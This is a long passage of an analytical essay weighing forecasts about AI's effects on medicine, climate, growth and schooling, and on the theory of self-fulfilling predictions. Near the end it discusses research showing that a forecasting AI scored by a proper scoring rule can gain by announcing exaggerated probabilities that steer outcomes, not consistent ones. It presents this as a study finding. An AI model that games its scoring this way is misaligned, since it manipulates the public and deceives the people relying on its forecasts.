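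Its Phase 2a trial ran for 12 weeks at 22 Chinese centres. According to AJMC, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo (17 people) or one of three dosing schedules (18 people each), and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which treatment. They mainly tested safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Drug Discovery and Development reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

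A gap of 119 millilitres is promising for a disease in which lungs normally only get worse. But it is the difference between groups of 18 and 17 people over three months. The 18 were also the best of three small groups, and picking the best group afterwards tends to make a drug look better than it is.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in the Phase 3 trial on 9 September. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres, give them the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast their lung capacity declines, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药*, 2026). Even complete success would therefore show only that the drug slows the decline, which is well short of a cure.

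The first patient took Insilico's drug in September 2026, and the trial's registry entry lists October 2029, 37 months later, as the expected date for the main results. Each patient is treated for only 12 of those months. Finding patients will take up most of the other 25. Designing the molecule faster would not have shortened the trial.

### Mathematics and medicine

AI has already sped up mathematics. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which few forecasters had expected so soon. In December a model at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The model constructed a transformation that doesn't, and a computer program checked the proof line by line.

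AI's proofs of unsolved theorems should change some people's minds about medicine, because they show that AI can have important new ideas. They also bring AI closer to meeting Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which includes proving such theorems. They are much weaker evidence about what would follow once AI meets that definition. Both Amodei and someone who expects clinical trials to hold AI back would have expected AI to succeed in mathematics first, so the proofs give little reason to prefer one view over the other.

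Mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly AI will cure disease, because many of the limits Amodei lists don't apply to it. A mathematician doesn't need cells, volunteers or measurements that no one has made yet. Proofs can also be checked quickly, so AI can be useful in mathematics even if nearly all its ideas are wrong. If one idea in 100 is right, a proof checker can reject the other 99 overnight. Testing 100 ideas in Phase 2 trials to find the good one, at perhaps $20 million and two years each, would cost a company $2 billion.

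Some of biology lies between these extremes. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades, and its developers could test it on unpublished structures. AI is most likely to have similar success on other problems where researchers have many measurements and a quick way to check predictions. They currently have neither for predicting whether a molecule will help a person with Alzheimer's.

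Scientific progress would appear much faster if a forecaster measured it by counting papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before other scientists have reviewed them, more than doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The recent increase does not mean that science now moves twice as fast as it did in 2024. Gault (2026) quotes the archive's complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami" papers, which slice one study into several. On 1 October the archive limited each author to two submissions a month while it looks for a better solution.

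Avasthi (2026) objects that this ties the pace of science to the free time of volunteer moderators, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Some researchers probably can, but the submission totals don't show how many, because a thin paper and a major proof each count as one submission. The totals do show that the bottleneck has moved, much as Amodei's framework would predict. Once papers became easy to write, there were too few people to read them. The count of 117 AI-enabled drugs needs the same caution, because companies can have many drugs in development without having cured anyone.

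### What to look for by 2030

The claim that AI will transform medicine implies several predictions that people can check within about four years. The thresholds below are matters of judgment, and readers who prefer others can choose them now.

| Observation | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib's Phase 3 result, due October 2029 | lung capacity declines clearly more slowly than on the placebo | no clear difference |
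| Phase 2 success rate of AI-originated drugs by the end of 2030, over at least 50 drugs | 60% or more | 40% or less |
| New drugs the FDA approves during 2030 (usually about 50) | 100 or more | 60 or fewer |
| Drugs that go from first human dose to FDA approval in under three years, 2027 to 2030, leaving out epidemic vaccines | ten or more | none or one |

The Phase 2 success rate is the most informative measure, because it tests whether AI has got better at understanding disease. If the true rate were still 40%, the chance of 30 or more successes in 50 trials would be only about 0.3%. The number of fast approvals directly tests Amodei's answer about trials. Rentosertib's result will get more publicity than it deserves, since it is one drug, and zasocitinib's approval would hardly matter.

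Bad results would count against Hassabis's claim more than Amodei's. If powerful AI arrives only in 2029, Amodei's five to ten years will have barely begun by the end of 2030. Hassabis's date of about 2035 is already doubtful. A drug that takes eight years after discovery has to leave the laboratory by 2027 to reach patients by 2035. There are about 7,000 rare diseases alone, and most have no approved treatment. At 50 new drugs a year, developing one for each disease would take 140 years. Finishing by the end of 2035 would require nearly 800 a year from January. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, an editor's review of the year in a trade journal, Dogum says of AI curing most diseases in ten years that "it's just not going to happen". That claim is as unconditional as any prophecy, but the arithmetic supports it.

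Cancer deaths would provide a good longer-term test of Amodei's forecast. If we count from the end of 2026 and the death rate keeps falling by 2% a year, it will be 82% of today's rate at the end of 2036. If AI has by then delivered 50 to 100 years of progress at the old pace, the rate will be between 13% and 36% of today's.

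## Claims that AI will fix the climate, raise living standards and improve schooling

Claims that AI will fix the climate, raise living standards or improve schooling are claims that things will go better with AI than they would have without it. Testing them requires a comparison like the one in a drug trial, between people who take the drug and similar people who don't. Economists and climate researchers have to model the world without AI, but education researchers can make the comparison directly by giving an AI tutor to some classes and not to others.

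### Betting on AI to fix the climate

Altman's 2024 promise about "fixing the climate" had no date. In June 2025 he added that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025). The energy claim therefore specifies a decade, but abundant energy helps the climate only if it is clean and people then burn less coal, oil and gas.

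Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in October 2024 that the world will miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (ITPro, *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*). TechSpot quotes him as adding that "we're not going to get there through conservation".

Schmidt is right that restricting AI would do little for the climate, because data centres cause only about 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel. But leaving AI alone does nothing about the other 99.5%. Governments don't face the choice he describes, because they can allow data centres and tax carbon at the same time. And if countries miss their goals because they are badly organised, as he says, a better battery would address that problem only indirectly. Temple (2024) made a similar objection to Altman,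 arguing that technological breakthroughs alone can't stop global warming.

### From 1.4 to 5.4 billion tonnes

Neither man estimated how much AI would cut emissions, but the International Energy Agency has. In *AI and climate change*, it calculates that existing uses of AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if companies adopted them widely. These uses include spotting methane leaks with satellites, choosing better routes for lorries and controlling the heating in large buildings. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the cut as about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035.

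Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, arrived at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, counting other greenhouse gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Their total has three parts:

| Sector | Yearly cut by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI has to bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more of what they could produce |
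| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | substitutes win 18 to 50% of the market instead of 8 to 14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5 to 0.6 | people share more journeys, and adoption of electric cars rises by 25 to 28 percentage points |

At the top of the range, more than half of the cut comes from food. That would require AI to find proteins that taste right, make them as cheap as meat and milk, and then help persuade people to switch, all within about nine years. The electricity figure is also optimistic. A solar panel's output depends mostly on the weather, so much of the extra 20% would have to come from power that grids currently reject. In most countries that is a few per cent of the total, though the share tends to rise as people install more panels.

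Stern and colleagues assume in their business-as-usual scenario that governments keep the climate pledges they have announced, and they count AI's contribution on top of that. Schmidt expects governments to miss their goals, so he can't simply use this estimate to support his bet.

### A potential is not a forecast

Both estimates are potentials, meaning the emissions cuts that would follow if people adopted the technology widely. A forecast must also include how likely they are to do so. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Anyone who quotes the 1.4 billion tonnes as what AI "will" save leaves out the condition that people adopt the technology widely.

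To get closer to a forecast, one can ask how much of the potential people would have to achieve before AI did more good than harm:

net cut = potential × share achieved − emissions from data centres − emissions from extra growth

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an update from 2026, supplies the other numbers. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and should use about 950 in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand. Their emissions should reach about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. People would therefore have to achieve a quarter of the 1.4 billion tonnes just to cancel them out. (That is slightly harsh on AI, because data centres also store photographs and stream films.)

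The IEA estimates that if AI makes the world richer, energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4% higher than otherwise. If that extra energy were as dirty as today's average, it would add 0.35 to 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions. People would have to achieve half of AI's potential emissions cuts to offset the low figure, and even achieving all of them would not offset the high one. Energy should be cleaner by 2035, so the true additions are probably smaller, but these figures don't establish that AI will reduce emissions.

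Stern and colleagues conclude that AI's benefits easily outweigh the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions they expect from data centres, but they left out the extra consumption that savings or growth can cause. They rightly point out that some effects of this kind could be good for the climate, but the good and bad effects they left out don't necessarily cancel out.

Even the full emissions cut that the IEA estimates AI could deliver is only about 8% of what is needed to halve today's emissions. Altman could fairly reply that the IEA excluded breakthroughs that AI might make in the next decade, which are what he had in mind, but then no estimate supports his promise.

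### What the companies cite

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) checked the evidence behind 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, taken from eight documents. Only 26% cited a published academic paper. Another 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing.

Google has made two claims about AI cutting emissions that rest on weak causal evidence. It repeatedly said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Ketan Joshi, a climate and energy analyst, traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google also reported that a mapping tool for rooftop solar power would help its partners to cut emissions by six million tonnes. According to the footnotes, that figure was the whole benefit of the solar panels installed with the tool's help. Google didn't say how many of those panels people would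 have installed anyway, which is needed to work out the tool's own effect.

Joshi also found that 97% of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as programs that predict the wind or read satellite images, whereas much of the growth in energy use comes from chatbots and other generative systems. He concludes that companies are using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the energy use of generative AI. The 97% is probably too high, because he counted claims as traditional when the type of AI was unclear or when they concerned chatbots built for a narrow purpose. Four of the eight documents came from Microsoft, so the sample is narrower than its size suggests. Friends of the Earth acknowledges in *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) that environmental groups commissioned the work.

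He also misreports Stern and colleagues as claiming a 36% reduction in global emissions. They claimed that AI could take the world 36% of the way from business as usual to a more ambitious path, in three sectors. He assessed only the written claims, not their calculations or the IEA's. A company's claim might be true even if it has no citation, but when over a third of the claims have none, the burden of proof is on the companies. Elsayed-Ali (2025) noted that emissions had meanwhile risen by 48% at Google and 29% at Microsoft.

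### Explosive growth or 0.66%

Altman expects "massive prosperity", as Morris quoted him, but does not say how much. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, put a number on the most extreme version. He studied whether AI could cause "explosive growth", which he defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% now. At 30% it would double in under three years.

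The case for explosive growth rests on the idea that people are the one input an economy can't quickly produce more of. If AI and robots could do people's work, a richer economy could build more of them and become richer still. AI and robots could also do research, which would make each robot more productive.

Daron Acemoglu reached a very different figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on a result known as Hulten's theorem, which says that when some tasks get slightly cheaper,

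gain in productivity = share of the economy those tasks make up × average saving on them.

Earlier studies suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of the economy. In experiments with writers and customer-service staff, AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so AI would save about 14.4% of the total cost of each task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

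The result depends on inputs that anybody can change:

| Assumptions | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Using AI is profitable for every task it can affect | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| The same, but AI affects half of all tasks and saves twice as much | 14.4% | 1.4% |

Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision and applied it to all kinds of AI, and the experiments tested chatbots from 2023 or earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030. If we use that in place of his 4.6% and keep his estimate of the savings, the gain is 2.6%, four times as large and several years sooner. The bottom row of the table would add slightly more to yearly growth than American productivity grew in a typical year of the 2010s, which would be a great success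 but far below 30%.

Believers in explosive growth can object that the formula only covers doing existing tasks more cheaply, and leaves out new products and faster research. This is a good objection. But their forecast has to pass a test of its own. Suppose AI does a share s of all work for nothing, and everyone moves to the remaining work, which gets no faster. Output can then grow by a factor of at most

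1 / (1 − s).

If AI did half of all work, output would double, which over a decade is growth of about 7% a year. Growth of 30% a year for a decade multiplies output by 13.8, so AI would have to do 93% of all work, including most nursing, plumbing and bricklaying. Somebody can consistently forecast this only if they expect either capable robots everywhere within ten years or software that makes the work AI doesn't do much faster.

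### What has happened to the economy so far

AI has so far raised American output mainly because companies are spending heavily on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices have also led shareholders to spend more, and including that effect brings the total to 0.6%. Furman warns that these estimates come from a single model and that a full assessment would need several approaches.

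These gains come from demand. A government that paid people to build pyramids would also raise GDP for as long as the work went on. AI will raise living standards lastingly only if it lets people produce more, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". In his model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth the next year would be about half a percentage point lower.

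The cost of the AI boom is much easier to estimate than its benefits. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032. This would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on building the canals, the railways or the highways. Such spending shows that investors expect large profits, which is some evidence about the future, but railway investors expected large profits too, and many lost their money.

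American productivity growth has picked up, and economists disagree about the cause. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Erik Brynjolfsson's optimistic view. Brynjolfsson thinks productivity follows a J-curve, in which companies first spend years reorganising themselves around a new technology, with little gain, and then enter a "harvest phase", which he thinks has begun.

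CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a reason for doubt. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder grew by only 0.07%. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise find small effects from AI so far, and think the causes of the recent improvement probably predate generative AI. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

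The sceptics have the stronger case at present. The J-curve could still be right, since it implies that the gains come late, but that also makes it easy to defend for a long time. Its supporters should name a year by which they expect the adjusted measure to be rising quickly.

### Three trials of AI tutors

In the same 2024 essay, Altman wrote that children would have virtual tutors giving personalised lessons in any subject and any language (quoted in *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, 2024). As a capability forecast, this has largely come true. Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested the impact, measuring whether children learn more as a result.

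Google DeepMind ran the first in Sierra Leone, using a tutor built on its own Gemini model, and reported it in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year test in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the tutor of the online learning service Khan Academy. The researchers set Khanmigo to coach pupils instead of giving them answers. Liu and colleagues studied a US university in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, published in October. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread.

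| Place | How students used the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | for eight weeks, with a teacher leading | mathematics scores rose by 0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | whenever they chose, during daily remedial mathematics sessions | small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| US university, 30 instructors | through access built into their courses | final grades fell by 0.37, comparing sections of the same course |

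A gain of 0.26 would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would drop them to about the 36th. A 2020 review that Oreopoulos co-wrote found an average gain of 0.37 across 96 randomised trials of human tutoring. The gain from AI in Sierra Leone was about 70% of that average. Google DeepMind equates it with more than a year of ordinary progress, but that figure is large partly because pupils there usually progress slowly. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor may widen the gap between pupils.

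The Tennessee pupils seldom used the tutor. If one pupil in ten uses a tutor seriously and gains 0.3, the average gain is 0.03, which a trial in 18 schools could hardly detect. The trial is therefore poor evidence about what a tutor does for pupils who work with it, but it is good evidence about what happens when a school makes one available, which is what a minister deciding whether to buy the software needs to know.

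The university result is the most worrying. It may have come about because students let the tutor do their thinking. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier experiments and found that students did better while they had AI help, but that results were mixed once they worked without it. The university study had only 30 instructors, though, so a few unusual classes could have affected its result a good deal.

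The three results don't contradict one another, because the trials tested different claims. "AI tutors improve learning" is too vague to be true or false, but "eight weeks of teacher-led use raises mathematics scores in Sierra Leone" specifies the pupils, treatment, duration and measure. Another team can repeat the trial in Ghana and forecast the result beforehand. Researchers are doing more of this work. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November update to the review by Fesler and colleagues, counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in March, but warns against generalising from them to all American schools.

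Some of the climate claims could go through the same process. A property company could let AI control the heating in half of its buildings, chosen at random, and compare the bills. A hundred such trials would replace many of the unsupported figures that Joshi found, though they would not show how AI will affect global emissions.

### Which problems lack intelligence

The Tennessee pupils had a tutor that could explain the mathematics, but they mostly didn't use it. Making the tutor more intelligent would have helped only if that had made them want to use it. The IEA's survey of energy companies found similar limits on what AI can do for the climate. The biggest barrier to using AI was a shortage of staff with digital skills, and companies also struggled with scattered data and security concerns.

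Some problems persist mainly because people don't know how to solve them. Nobody knows how to make cement without emissions as cheaply as ordinary cement, and an AI that worked it out would remove a real obstacle. Other problems persist even though people know what would help, because someone would have to pay for a power line, give up a view, or agree to close a coal mine that employs half the town.

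Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan base a research programme on this distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. In November 2026 all three announced a non-profit laboratory and set out their position on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way.

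Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of AI's effects. Finding an obstacle is therefore where the analysis should begin. If clinical trials are what delays new drugs, the next question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with two opposing ones. Many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics think superintelligence will sweep the obstacles aside, while other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

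This is the most useful position of the three, because it directs attention to things people can measure and change. Kapoor and colleagues are less fair to their opponents. The prediction they cite as typical of the first group, a century of progress in a few years, comes from an essay by Amodei that lists and discusses five kinds of obstacle. Their own main claim, that organisations will set the pace, also needs a date and a number, because it is consistent with AI transforming an industry in three years or in thirty.

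The best reply is that very capable AI could reduce the obstacles themselves. For example, robots could build power lines, and AI could prepare the permits. Altman argues in *Three Observations*, a 2025 post, that the costs of intelligence and energy limit many things, and that the prices of many goods will eventually fall dramatically as both get cheaper.

Cheaper technology can even solve the problem of getting countries to agree. Suppose it costs a country $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and this prevents $200 of damage around the world, of which $5 is at home. The world gains if the country acts, but the country itself loses $45, however intelligent its government is. If AI reduced the cost to $4, the country would gain by acting alone, without a treaty. Something like this has happened with solar electricity, which became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023. Countries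 that had never cared much about emissions began to install solar panels. Global emissions still rose, because demand for energy also grew and installing solar panels doesn't by itself close coal plants.

AI might help with bargaining too, by using satellite images to check whether countries keep their promises or by finding a compromise that negotiators had missed. But it will help both sides. A program that quickly drafts planning applications can also quickly draft large numbers of objections to them. And where people disagree about who should bear a cost, someone must still bear it under a better proposal. Altman himself expected that land might become much more expensive, and land is a large part of housing costs in many cities.

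The AI industry is a good test of the reply because it has the most capable systems and strong reasons to build quickly. So far the evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues. The IEA's 2026 update describes data-centre developers waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and transformers, and a shortage of memory chips that the agency expects to last until at least the end of 2027. Some American developers plan to avoid the grid queue by building their own gas-fired power stations, which would harm the climate. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, of which roughly a third, or $14 billion, is for buildings, land and power. If AI does make building cheaper, that third should be falling noticeably in real terms by 2030, and so should the wait for a grid connection.

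## Forecasts that change the outcome, and forecasters with something to gain

Investors pay for AI campuses because they believe forecasts of what AI will do, and the campuses then make some of those forecasts more likely to come true. Such forecasts are reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes how likely they are to come true. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit.

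Merton described an imaginary bank that is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, the bank fails within days. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in a way that "makes the originally false conception come true". Whoever started the rumour can then point to the ruined bank as proof. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that the prediction doesn't come true. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it.

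Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helped to cause the event or to prevent it. In the Greek story, an oracle warns the king of Thebes that his son will kill him. The king abandons the baby, who survives, grows up not knowing who his father is, and kills him in a quarrel.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster can account for that reaction in the forecast. Herbert Simon, who soon afterwards made his failed prediction about chess, argued the same about election forecasts.

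Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let f(p) be the true chance of an event after somebody publicly gives it a chance of p. The forecast is consistent if

p = f(p).

The graph of f fits in a square, with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting true chance up the side. A forecast is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, because the two chances are equal there. If f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump, the graph must touch the diagonal as it crosses from the left edge to the right, so at least one consistent forecast exists.

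Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts precautions that cut the chance by half a point. For forecasts of up to 20%,

f(p) = 0.10 − 0.5p.

A forecaster who announces 10% brings the true chance down to 5%. Correcting the forecast to 5% makes people relax, and the chance rises to 7.5%. A forecast p equals the chance it produces when p = 0.10 − 0.5p, which gives 0.10/1.5, or about 6.7%. Repeated corrections approach this figure.

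If people react three times as strongly, the consistent forecast is 4%, but repeatedly correcting the forecast no longer leads to it. A warning of 10% removes the risk, so the next forecast is 0%. The risk then returns to 10%, and the public swings between alarm and complacency.

To find the consistent figure, a forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast. If people react only half as much as in the first example, the consistent figure is 8% instead of 6.7%. J. S. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a consistent forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

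Sudden jumps in how people react to a forecast also cause trouble. Suppose a government bans a technology whenever the published risk is 5% or more, and the ban cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because a forecast below 5% leaves the risk at 10% and any other lowers it to 1%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated over many cases however people react. Here the forecaster could announce slightly under 5% four times in nine and exactly 5% the rest of the time. Disasters would then follow about 5% of the announcements, but the forecaster's random choice would determine which technologies were banned.

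There can also be several consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. With the reaction they assume, 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent, so whichever of these the AI announces becomes the actual probability. The AI would expect the same Brier score, 0.09, for announcing 10% as for announcing 90%, so if it cared only about its score, it would have no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely.

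Reflexivity also breaks the rule that honesty pays. In the first disaster example, the expected Brier score for announcing p is

0.1 − 0.7p + 2p²,

which is lowest at 17.5%. That exaggerated warning frightens people into cutting the true chance to 1.25%, and the forecaster expects a score of 0.039. The consistent forecast of 6.7% would score 0.062. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a consistent one.

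People who make promises have the same temptation. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which the true chance moves towards the forecast. Suppose a success initially has a 70% chance, and the forecast moves that chance halfway towards itself. Someone who announces 100% raises the chance to 85% and expects a score of 0.15, where lower is better, while someone who honestly says 70% expects 0.21.

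### Grading a warning that people heeded

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters like the one in the first example, people take precautions, and about five happen. The 10% was right as an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had reacted, and the warnings prevented about five disasters. On a calibration chart, though, the forecaster would seem to have exaggerated the risk by a factor of two, and marking the forecaster down for that would penalise warnings that worked.

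The difficulty is that anybody whose disaster fails to arrive can say that people listened. To make this excuse checkable, a forecaster can say beforehand which response would lower the risk, and by how much. Others can then look for places where people didn't respond. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers would misread the year "00", and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, where people had done much less, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. (It doesn't prove it, since those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had fixed.)

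It is unclear whether Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% allows for the alarm it helped to cause. If he meant the risk without new precautions, and governments then take strong ones, survival until 2036 will be even weaker evidence against his estimate.

### What forecasts about AI bring about

Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talented people, which can speed up development, and they may also persuade regulators to hurry. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts of slow progress can discourage investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore said had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. By 1994 the American chip industry was using the law as the baseline for its shared plans.

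Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, would probably not count this as one, because his definition requires that the people involved don't realise their own belief is producing the result. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they all know this, so it is a convention. Chip makers also knew that their belief was helping to produce the result, and it would have achieved nothing if transistors had been impossible to shrink. Biggs contrasts productive investments with bubbles, in which money from new investors pays the returns promised to earlier ones, until new investors run out. Belief can sustain either for a while, so the fact that forecasts have attracted investment in AI doesn't show whether that investment is productive or a bubble.

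The feedback should be strongest when the people who hear a forecast also determine the outcome, as *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues about prediction markets and finance. Investors and engineers largely determine how fast AI improves, so capability forecasts are fairly reflexive. Forecasts about curing disease are less reflexive, because a forecast can attract funding for more trials but can't change whether a molecule works.

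Warnings could also raise the risk. Merton gives the example of two countries that believe war is inevitable and answer each other's defensive preparations with their own, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. AI companies that expect a rival to build superintelligence may likewise hurry and spend less time on safety, and a warning that AI could kill everyone also advertises how powerful it might be. If each percentage point in the forecast added half a point to the risk, f(p) would be 0.10 + 0.5p. Announcing 10% would then raise the true chance to 15%, and the consistent forecast would be 20%. So two people who agree that the risk would be 10% without any forecast could honestly publish 6.7% and 20%, because one expects precautions and the other expects a race. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

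Recht goes further and says that AI 2027 and similar scenarios "are design documents, not forecasts". In his view, their writers collect what engineers, executives and investors say they want, and companies with enormous budgets then set about building it. Predicting the result would therefore take little skill, because the writers already know what the companies plan to build.

A plan can still be the basis of a forecast if someone estimates how likely the builders are to succeed. *The Reverent in the Right* (Recht, 2026) notes that Anthropic's 2021 pitch already included automating coding, which has largely happened. Recht also concedes that none of the critics on a reading list he made in 2019 would have expected it to work so well. The plan alone was not enough, because someone also had to judge whether the technology would work, and the people selling it judged this better than the critics.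 Recht's interpretation also fits poorly when a forecast is about something companies don't control. By his own account, AI 2027 predicted that the stock market would rise by 30% in 2026, which investors would have loved, but this did not happen.

He is less convincing when he says that the companies want a machine god to rule the Earth, whether it kills people or keeps them as pets. Plenty of people in the industry do want superintelligence, but AI 2027 includes human extinction as a warning, and someone who forecasts a disaster may be trying to prevent it.

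### Predictions as orders

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks predictions have always been a way to gain power. Her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, compares the makers of today's algorithmic forecasts with ancient oracles and medieval astrologers. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) quotes the book's central lesson, that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". She thinks a prediction can shift political influence even when the forecaster is sincere.

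A week after Hubinger's post, Véliz (2026) applied this to AI in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*. She argues that executives who say their product will be the most important in history are selling it, and that people who believe them will buy it and help make the claim true. Many predictions therefore contain "veiled orders", and believing them uncritically "amounts to obeying in advance". The historian Timothy Snyder used "obeying in advance" to describe citizens who give an authoritarian government what it wants before it asks. Executives might also frighten people into handing over power by promising to control the terrifying thing they are building.

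This describes sales forecasts well. Véliz points out that people have already rejected camera glasses once, whatever their makers predicted. She is also right that a prediction can't fulfil itself unless people act on it, but it can still come true without their help. In the first disaster example, the danger is greatest when everybody ignores the warning. Her advice not to be cowed suits a product launch better than a real hazard, and people can tell which they face only by looking at the evidence.

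Véliz also argues that predictions are never facts, because facts belong to the present and the past. Even if she is right, forecasters can be calibrated about rain without having facts about tomorrow. She also still relies on prediction, since she prefers to describe the future she wants and what would bring it about, using "causal relationships we have some understanding of". Such descriptions are conditional predictions, the kind Popper recommended. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, objects to its advice to take less interest in the future and in worldly power. He says people who are trying to stop a tyrant from bombing civilians can't follow that advice.

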